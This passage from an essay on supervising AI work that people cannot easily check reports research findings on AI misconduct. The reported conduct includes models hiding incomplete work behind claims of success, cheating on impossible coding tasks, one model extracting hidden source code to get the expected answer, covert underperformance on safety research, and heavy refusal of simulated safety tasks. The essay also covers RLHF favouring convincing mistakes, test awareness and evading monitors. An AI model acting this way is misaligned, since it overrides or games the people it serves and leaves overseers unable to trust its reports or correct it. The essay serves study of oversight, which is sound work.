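Most AI use is everyday, and there is a good argument that it will stay that way. People ask for things they can use, and an answer is less useful to someone who can't tell whether it is right. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions with Claude, suggests that even scientists fit this pattern. According to Business Science Daily's summary of the findings, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest. Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing alone made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

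People can often use an answer without being able to judge it, contrary to the argument's assumption. They routinely trust surgeons and mechanics whose work they can't assess, relying on a license, a reputation or a history of good results. An AI that does well on the tasks its users can check will earn some of the same trust on tasks they can't. If so, a good record on easily checked requests is likely to bring in more that are hard to judge.

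There is also direct evidence that people delegate more when a product makes it easy. Anthropic's June report compares chat and Cowork with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works as an agent, mainly on software. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, users left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code. The median session that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. About two thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. Over 13 rounds, a user can see the post take shape and object at each stage, whereas a user who sends one prompt has only the finished post to go by. Seeing only the finished product is usually enough to judge a blog post, but much less so for a financial model.

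These arguments are compatible if they concern different quantities. The share of *requests* that are hard to judge could stay at a few percent, or even fall as more casual users arrive, while the share of AI *work* that nobody has judged rises quickly, because a single request can now start days of work. Most of the evidence for this rise comes from Anthropic, whose employees use AI far more than most people do, so it may better indicate where other companies are heading than what they do now.

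### Counting requests and weighing them

A small share of requests can also carry most of the consequences. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are hard to judge and each matters 100 times as much as one of the others. The 20 then have a total weight of 2,000 and the other 980 a weight of 980, so the hard-to-judge requests carry 2,000/2,980, or 67%, of the stakes. In general, if a share *p* of requests is hard to judge and each matters *k* times as much as the rest,

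share of the stakes = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

| Share of requests | Each matters 10 times as much | Each matters 100 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |

If hard-to-judge requests have on average 100 times the stakes of other requests (*k* = 100), they still account for about half of the total stakes when their share of requests is halved from 2% to 1%. An error in estimating *k* can easily matter more than an error in the count, and nobody has good data on *k*.

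Wages are sometimes used as a stand-in for the value of work. In the June report, work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as those matched to the worst-paid third. The kinds of output for which users delegated the most also tended to use the most tokens. More valuable work therefore seems to involve more text and more delegation, which both make it harder to check.

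However, wages differ between occupations by far less than a factor of 100, and they can be a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A short question about whether two drugs are safe together can have higher stakes than a long statistical report. In an extreme case, an AI's conclusion that a new model is safe to release could matter more than everything else it wrote that year.

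### A study that would measure the share

Logs alone can't provide the answer, because they contain neither ground truth nor a test of the person who received the answer. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups studied aggregate data on how people use Claude. Measuring the share would require more access than that, including volunteers who let researchers see their requests. A workable study might run as follows:

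1. Count a request as everything from the user's instruction to the point where she accepts the result or gives up. Otherwise one Claude Code session, which the software splits into many API calls, would count as many requests.
2. Draw 1,000 requests at random from volunteers' use of chat, agents and the API. Record how long each user spent on the answer, what tools she used and what she did with it.
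3. Have a model and a person sort the requests into likely easy and likely hard, and choose 200 for close study, taking more from the likely hard ones. Include some that look easy, and weight the results to undo the oversampling.
4. Collect four model-written answers to each of the 200 requests, two right and two wrong, with two specialists checking each one independently.
5. Test people with the same background, time and tools as the original user on these answers, and work out their approval rates separately for each type of request.
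6. Call a type of request hard to judge if their approval raises the odds that an answer is right by less than some factor, such as three, fixed before anyone sees the data.

Step 4 takes the most time. If each check takes 109 minutes, as reviews did in GDPval, then 1,600 checks would take about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. A large AI company could afford that. Checking all 1,000 requests this way would take five times as long.

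It would be tempting to save this money by letting the model in step 3 count the hard requests on its own. Suppose 2% are hard, and the model flags 80% of those but also flags 5% of the easy ones. It will flag 6.5% of all requests, more than three times the true number. Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false flag rate) / (detection rate − false flag rate).

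In this example, the estimate is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%. When hard requests are rare, a small error in the false flag rate for easy requests can change the estimate a lot. Using 6% instead of the correct 5% would lower it to 0.7%.

Sampling adds uncertainty. Even with perfect classification, finding 20 hard requests among 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. Hard requests' share of the total stakes would be less certain, because it might depend on two or three requests with very serious consequences. To estimate it, the researchers could ask users and specialists how much harm an undetected error would cause, and sample more heavily from areas such as medicine, finance and security.

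For some requests, the specialists won't be able to agree on which answers are right, or won't be able to judge them at all. The study should report these requests separately, because dropping them would remove the hardest cases from the count. Counting them would also give a rough first estimate of how often a second opinion doesn't help.

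## What happens to intent alignment as requests get harder

If AIs tried equally hard on every request and reported their failures honestly, users could trust an AI's account of what it had done even when they couldn't judge its answer. But training for approval pushes models to behave worse where evaluators are weakest, and evidence from 2024 to 2026 suggests that some models do. Much of that evidence also fits other explanations, because several kinds of failure can produce the same wrong answer.

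### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a charity's treasurer asks an AI agent to find out why her accounts are $4,000 out. It returns a spreadsheet that balances and a confident but wrong explanation. The agent may have interpreted the request as only to make the totals match, and added an entry to do that. It may have searched for the cause and blamed the wrong invoice. Or it may have found no explanation and made up a plausible one.

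By Christiano's definition, the agent was aligned with her in the first two cases but not in the third. She can't tell from the spreadsheet which case she is in, but she can do things that should affect the three differently. These are rules of thumb:

| What she does | It misread her | It tried and failed | It made the answer look good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spells out what she wants | The problem usually goes away | Little changes | Little changes, unless she forbids the particular trick |
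| Asks whether it found the cause | It describes the task it thought it had | It stands by its answer or says it is unsure | It may concede that it didn't |
| Runs the request several times | The same misreading tends to recur | The mistakes often vary | The mistakes vary, but they all hide the gap |
| Says which part an accountant will check | Little changes | Little changes | That part improves more than the rest |

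The last row is a crude version of an experiment that researchers do more carefully. A model whose goal is to follow instructions behaves the same way as one whose goal is a high score, as long as following instructions earns the high score. To separate them, researchers have to change what the model believes about its graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, they instilled the beliefs by training models on invented documents. An easier option is to write the start of the model's reasoning for it. For example, researchers could insert a recollection that OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotation marks but the grader prefers double ones, and see which the model uses.

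Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which can settle whether a misleading answer was an honest mistake. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted its cheating in summaries for users, while calling the same strategies cheating in its reasoning. Those summaries are therefore hard to explain as honest mistakes.

Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence. In its report on the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI found that automated monitoring of a model's reasoning revealed much more than monitoring its actions alone. But on some health questions, GPT-5.5 was more likely to answer with the patient's own diagnosis even though its reasoning was wary of that diagnosis and didn't visibly rely on it.

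### Why training for approval can favor convincing mistakes

RLHF pushes a model to raise the share of its answers that evaluators approve. With *p*, *a* and *f* as before (the share of answers that are right, and the shares of right and wrong answers that evaluators approve), that share is

P(approval) = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The model can raise this number by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Raising *p* by one percentage point raises approval by *a* − *f* points, and raising *f* by one point raises it by 1 − *p* points. So, point for point, training favors more convincing mistakes whenever

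1 − *p* > *a* − *f*.

On an easy request, the model might be right 90% of the time, and evaluators might approve 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. An extra point of accuracy then adds 0.85 points of approval, while an extra point of persuasiveness adds only 0.1. On the harder requests in the earlier worked example, the model is right 30% of the time and the evaluator approves 40% of wrong answers. If the evaluator still approves 90% of right answers, an extra point of accuracy adds 0.5 points and an extra point of persuasiveness adds 0.7. The table shows the effects of some larger changes on those harder requests, under the same assumption.

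| Change to the model | Answers that are right | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| More accurate | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| More convincing | 30% | 50% | 62% |
| Less accurate, much more convincing | 25% | 60% | 67.5% |

Training for approval would select the last model, which is right least often. The problem also reinforces itself, because once evaluators approve 60% of wrong answers, an extra point of accuracy raises approval by only 0.3 points.

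This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tendencies produced the approved answers, such as citing figures or leaving out doubts. The size of the effect depends on whether accuracy or persuasiveness is easier to learn, and in real training the two don't improve in equal steps. Accuracy is usually harder to improve on hard requests, which makes the problem worse. But developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, where *f* can be close to zero and persuasion adds almost no reward.

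The false approval rate can also rise without the model becoming more misleading. Imagine 100 wrong answers, of which 50 contain obvious errors that evaluators approve 10% of the time and 50 contain subtle errors that they approve 70% of the time. Evaluators approve 40 of the 100. If training corrects 40 of the answers with obvious errors and changes nothing else, they approve 36 of the remaining 60 wrong answers. The false approval rate rises from 40% to 60%, even though the model makes fewer mistakes and evaluators approve fewer of them. A supervisor therefore also needs to know whether accuracy changed.

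### An experiment with hurried evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both on two tasks with known answers. In one, based on the QuALITY dataset, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, based on the APPS dataset, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

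The researchers had people judge the answers of two small models, each with seven billion parameters, before and after RLHF. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on this kind of question and the other on the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Passing the two simplest tests also predicted people's verdicts better than true correctness did.

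The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False approval rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
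| False approval rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that the false approval rate increased by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% in each case. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

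Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 points while their correctness barely changed. The models made about as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes were harder to catch. If the models had only stopped making obvious mistakes, their correctness would have risen too. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions can't explain why those rates rose.

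The evaluators' comments help explain how this worked. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory. On the programming task, the trained model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so the evaluators had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the dataset's tests, and its evaluator easily found the mistake.

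A further experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best evidence that the reward caused this. When they trained the models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. So the models could have improved at the tasks, but training for approval made them better at convincing people instead.

At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could read it properly within the three-minute limit. The experiment shows what happens when evaluators lack time, and its figures should not be applied to evaluators who have enough. The programming result comes from only ten students, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). The seven-billion-parameter models from 2023 also differ greatly from current ones. The mechanism is more likely to generalize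 than the exact figures.

The models may not have represented their wrong answers as deceptive. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, which had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained programming model. Either the probe doesn't transfer to this kind of model, or the model had nothing resembling an intention to mislead.

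### Overselling on work that is hard to check

If the mechanism operates in current models, it should show up mainly on work that neither people nor automatic tests can easily check. Ryan Greenblatt described this pattern in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large and unusual research projects, often with agents working for long periods on their own. He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They tended to skip the parts that were hard to do and hard to check automatically.

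In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, the model said it hadn't.

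Direct questions often had this effect. A model once showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample from a dataset it had built, without mentioning that the questions gave away part of their own answers. It pointed out the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. This makes an honest mistake less likely, since the model could recognize the problem. It isn't conclusive, because the question is itself a hint. Greenblatt mentions another case in which he asked for a routine review and the model kept asking him where the issue was, though there was none. A supervisor who uses this test should also ask the question about work she knows to be sound, to see how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there.

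Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything, and suspects the pattern comes from various habits that earned rewards when graders couldn't check the work properly. He also warns that his projects are unusual, that he is guessing at the models' motives, and that some of the examples may be failures of ability. People who work closely with a model on ordinary programming probably see much less of this. He gives no overall counts, so his account is better evidence that the behavior exists than of how common it is.

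Some readers thought the essay was too generous to the models, which in their view were just doing whatever training would have rewarded. Others thought overselling was the lesser danger, because people notice it even on fairly easy tasks and companies will fix it. They worried more about a later model that is intent-aligned but leaves its user no safer, because it sincerely tries, fails on the hard parts, and produces a solution that convinces both people and itself.

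Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and about 45% likely that it would virtually disappear. But he thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and automatic checks don't help.

### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

Some developers give models programming tasks that are impossible as stated. For example, a test might require a function to return the wrong result. An honest model has to say it can't do the task, so if a model passes, the tester knows it cheated. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the website All Things How give these cheating rates for three Claude models from early 2026.

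| Model | No special instruction | Instructed not to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All of these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been as few as 40 attempts. If so, the difference between 45% and 37.5% could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals would be about 31% to 60% and 24% to 53%. The drop from 45% to 12.5% would be much too large to attribute to chance.

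An instruction not to cheat eliminated nearly three quarters of Opus 4.7's cheating, so the model may often have thought the user wanted it to pass the tests. It can't have misread the user in the same way in the 12.5% of cases where it still cheated. Such instructions don't always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%), while Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction.

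OpenAI's models have a similar problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite a result that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. This rate isn't comparable with the Claude figures, because a model can cheat and admit it, or do nothing and claim success. For a user who can't check the work, the false claim is more serious than the cheating.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, cheated on tasks that were possible to solve. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR did not present any of its estimates of the model's capability as reliable. The model's 50% time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts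 as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400) if those attempts are dropped. METR also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and OpenAI had reported them. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did in Apollo Research's evaluations. It may have been worse at recognizing tests or may have recognized them without saying so.

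### Whether the errors have a direction

A model with a wrong goal should fail in a consistent way, while a model that is simply out of its depth may fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to ask how AIs fail on harder tasks. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

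Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = (total variance over all questions) / (total error over all questions).

Take two models that each get 40% of answers wrong, and score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The first always fails the same 40 of 100 questions. Its variance is zero, so its error-incoherence is too. The second fails every question 40% of the time. Its average score is 0.6, so its squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, its variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and its error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40, or 60%. (For multiple-choice questions the researchers mainly used a version of the formula based on probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.)

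The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how the AI would behave in safety-relevant situations. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Length is partly a sign of difficulty, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although about as accurate.

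Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend there was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a procedure that finds the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

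Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, they are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This would be fairly good news for a supervisor, because running a request several times would expose many of the errors, and averaging the answers would remove some of them. In the example above, averaging eight answers from the second model would cut its variance from 0.24 to 0.03 and leave its bias unchanged.

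However, the study has little bearing on training for approval. The researchers measured bias only on tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing on those tasks. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. Training for approval does this when evaluators can't judge the answers.

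The measure can also miss a direction that the errors share. If a user asks ten times for a quotation that supports her argument, a model might invent ten different quotations. These errors would look almost random when compared with the true text, even though all ten would support her argument. A measure of how much they pleased her would show no randomness. In Greenblatt's examples, the excuses also differed but nearly always made the work look more complete than it was.

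### Better audit scores

However, developers' own tests show a marked improvement. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes automated audits in which one AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave and another model judges the result. The scenarios include a request for help shopping on the dark web and an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent by harming people. Anthropic's Claude models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's models have almost never resorted to blackmail or similar acts in the company's tests. Leike credits fairly simple additions to the training data.

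Models may behave well because they recognize the tests. Anthropic found some evidence of this in Opus 4.5 and removed a set of training data that was causing it. The finished model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned, so Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the progress. The trend continued into 2026, when Opus 4.7 scored modestly better than Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored best, according to All Things How.

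Opus 4.7 cheated on impossible coding tasks exactly as often as Opus 4.6 when nobody told it not to. A model can improve on most of what an audit covers and still do badly when it has no honest way to succeed. An audit also depends on a judge that can recognize misbehavior. Blackmail is easy to recognize, but a research report that leaves out a failed experiment may get past the judge for the same reason it gets past the user.

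Greenblatt raises another problem with comparing models on the same tests. In his experience, misbehavior is most common near the limit of what a model can do. For example, a model might misbehave on 30% of tasks near its limit and 2% of easier ones. A test of the harder tasks would give a rate of 30%. The next model's rate on that test would fall to 2% if the tasks were all easy for it, even if it still misbehaved on 30% of new tasks near its own limit. Users who give each new model harder work would notice no improvement.

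### Whether intent alignment is arriving by default

Some researchers think intent alignment is happening more or less by default. They observe that more reinforcement learning has produced models that are mostly helpful and that take effort to make dishonest, whereas older theories predicted that strong optimization would give AIs goals alien to people. They attribute this outcome to the human writing that models learn from, which contains a detailed picture of good behavior that a little further training can bring out.

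They also regard many famous failures as misreadings of intent. In one test, a model playing a stock trader received an inside tip, its colleagues pressed it for profits, and it made the illegal trade. It could reasonably have inferred that its employers wanted this. Instructions that strongly discouraged insider trading almost eliminated it, much as an instruction reduced Opus 4.7's cheating.

Critics respond with examples from everyday use. One user asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that suited his purpose. He saw this as an attempt to look good, since the model had apparently failed to read the document and didn't tell him. Others saw an ordinary error. They argued that a model making up a weather report will produce something that looks like a weather report, even without a motive. Both explanations predict the same invented quotations, so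 more such examples won't settle the argument. It would help to know whether the model is more likely to report that it can't read the document when it expects someone to check the quotations against the original.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed in late 2025 that current models are quite well aligned, but argued that the hard part of the problem begins when people can no longer review what models do. Reviewers wanted AI help with transcripts only because of their length, and nothing in them was fundamentally beyond human understanding. The misaligned models that researchers had found so far were also easy to recognize, often because they stated their bad intentions in their reasoning. Developers could therefore see each problem and train it away. Their success is weak evidence about how well alignment will work when nobody can see the problems.

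Optimists reply that each aligned model can help developers supervise the next, which is only slightly more capable. Hubinger also calls this the main hope, but he expects the gap between successive models to widen, and he said that Anthropic still relied heavily on direct human review. Whether the gap is widening depends on how capability is measured. Time horizons grow exponentially, while some combined measures of benchmark performance rise in a roughly straight line, but neither measures how hard it is for one model to supervise the next.

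Hubinger's point seems stronger for the requests considered here, because most of the evidence for alignment by default comes from behavior that people could check. That evidence supports trusting current models on ordinary requests much more than on requests whose answers people can't check. The models' good record leaves open whether they will behave badly on those harder requests.

### Isolating the effect of difficulty

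No evidence so far clearly shows that harder requests make models less aligned, because hard requests differ from easy ones in several ways at once. On hard requests, the model fails more often, evaluators catch fewer mistakes, the work takes longer, and the task is less like those in training.

The number of misleading answers can rise simply because the number of failures does. If a model fails on 10% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, and conceals half of its failures in both groups, users will get concealed failures on 5% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones. The model is no less honest on the hard requests. It just has more to be dishonest about. The better measure is the share of failures that it conceals:

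concealment rate = (failures that the model reports as successes) / (all failures).

Even this needs a correction, because a model can't disclose a failure it hasn't noticed. Researchers could show the finished work to a fresh copy of the same model, ask it to look for problems, and count only the failures it finds. They should also include some sound work to measure how often the copy reports problems that don't exist.

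They would then need to vary separately how hard a task is for the model and how hard it is for the evaluator. One way is to train two copies of a model on the same programming tasks. For one copy, graders run a full set of tests. For the other, they have a few minutes to read the code. The researchers would then give both copies new tasks, some of which they can do easily and some of which they usually fail, and compare the concealment rates. There are three outcomes to look for:

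- If the rate is about the same everywhere, the extra misleading answers on hard requests come from extra failures.
- If it rises with the difficulty of the task in both copies, then difficulty itself matters, even when graders could check everything in training.
- If it is higher in the copy with the hurried graders, on tasks of equal difficulty, then weak evaluation is to blame.

Wen and colleagues ran an early version of the third test when they compared training on approval with training on true correctness. The results matched what the approval mechanism predicts, but they used small models and didn't vary task difficulty.

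Matched tasks can rule out difficulty as an explanation for poor performance. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research, and that the model didn't say it was doing worse work. Open refusals are much easier to deal with, because the user at least knows that she has to find another way to do the work. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to help with 33% of simulated safety research tasks, down from 88% for Opus 4.6.

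Researchers would have to extrapolate from requests that somebody can judge to requests that nobody can. A concealment rate that stayed level as evaluators got weaker would be some reason for confidence, but if the rate rose steadily, it would be hard to argue that it stops rising just where people can no longer measure it.

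## Restating a request so that its answer can be checked

A supervisor can sometimes get a reliable verdict without judging the answer. If she can specify what a good answer must satisfy, and a computer can test whether it does, she has to judge only the specification. For example, she may understand a one-line theorem even if its proof would take her years to follow. This method should be the first choice when it is available, because the false approval rate can be close to zero however capable the AI is. Persuasive writing can't get a false proof past a proof checker. The remaining danger is that an answer satisfies the specification but isn't what the user wanted.

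Specifications differ in how much they guarantee. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Specification | What it requires | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | A statement precise enough for a proof checker | Whether the statement means what the user intended |
| Hidden tests | Many cases with known results, which the AI can't see | Mistakes on cases outside the tests |
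| Measurable outcome | A number that tracks what the user wants, and time to wait for it | Harm that the number doesn't reflect, and luck |
| Grading rubric | Someone who knows what a good answer contains | Whatever nobody thought to list, and the grader's own mistakes |

A proof holds for every case its statement covers, while tests check only a sample. An outcome covers only what the user tried. A rubric still depends on someone's judgment, but it breaks that judgment into smaller questions.

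### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), it is the most popular such language among mathematicians. It comes with Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics.

Lean treats a proof as data with a definite structure. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that there is a number with a certain property consists of such a number and a proof that it has the property. To show that 91 isn't prime, for example, one can give the numbers 7 and 13 and a calculation showing that 7 × 13 = 91. A small program called the kernel checks the proof against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects it if a step is missing or has the wrong sign.

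It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. An AI can try thousands of bad ideas, as long as the final proof passes the check. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, stresses that the trusted kernel is small and that other programs can check exported proofs independently (*Lean*, a talk from May 2026).

Restating a request so that a machine can check the answer can save people a lot of reading. *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers have passed the proof, according to the article, and no person has read it. The hypothesis itself takes only a few lines to state using definitions already in Mathlib.

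The supervisor, or an expert acting for her, still has some work to do:

1. Read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, and compare them with the request.
2. Compile the code in an isolated environment, because AI-written code could do something harmful when it runs.
3. Look for gaps. Lean lets an author write "sorry" where a proof should be, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that everything built on that step then gets through as well. An author can also add new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.
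4. Run a second checker that somebody else wrote, in case the first has a bug.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the blog Xena, had trouble with step 2. Anthropic had asked him to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Claude, but his machine ran out of memory. He writes in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Step 4 matters too, because Lean has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through.

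### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

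OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code, and a proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

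By mid-November, still only three manuscripts had been withdrawn, less than 1% of the nearly 400 without Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the others are right, because an error is found only if somebody reads far enough. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven experts in formalization (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) found "astonishing and important mathematics" in the release but thought most of the written explanations were impenetrable. They also said that many of the informal versions differ from their formal counterparts, some subtly and some significantly.

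Expert review alone could hardly keep up with the 722 manuscripts released in October. In February, OpenAI had published attempts at only ten research problems, from a challenge called First Proof. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in this challenge is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the attempts were likely correct, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. One that it had been confident about was wrong, and several others were still under review.

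### How a request gets lost in translation

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

If a user asked an AI to prove this version, the AI would fail and somebody would probably discover why. But if she asked whether it is true, the AI could disprove it in one line, and Lean would accept the proof, which would appear to refute a theorem that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s.

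Lean has other conventions that can surprise a reader. Subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. Contradictory assumptions can also mislead, because anything can be proved from them. A theorem about "every even prime greater than 2" is true regardless of its conclusion, since there are no such primes.

Specifications for programs can fail in the same way. Suppose a shop owner wants a program that sorts her customers by name, and she specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this for every input. She also has to require that the output contain exactly the customers she put in. It helps to look, perhaps with another AI's help, for the simplest useless answer that would pass, and to tighten the specification until that answer fails.

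Whether a formal statement is close enough depends on what the user needs. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns puzzles with *n* on-off switches and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, and says that the time needed to solve the hardest ones grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. Both companies' papers describe a faster algorithm, whose exponent grows like

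*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean code proves a slightly weaker result, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n* in the exponent. Either exponent divided by *n* tends to zero, so either result refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The Lean proof is therefore enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false, but not for one who wants to cite the faster running time.

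Anthropic put its own formal statement in a short file so that people could compare it with the paper, and acknowledged that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." The company had AI models make the comparison instead. Other instances of the same model had also reviewed the proof, and copies of one model may well misread a statement in the same way.

### How often formal statements miss

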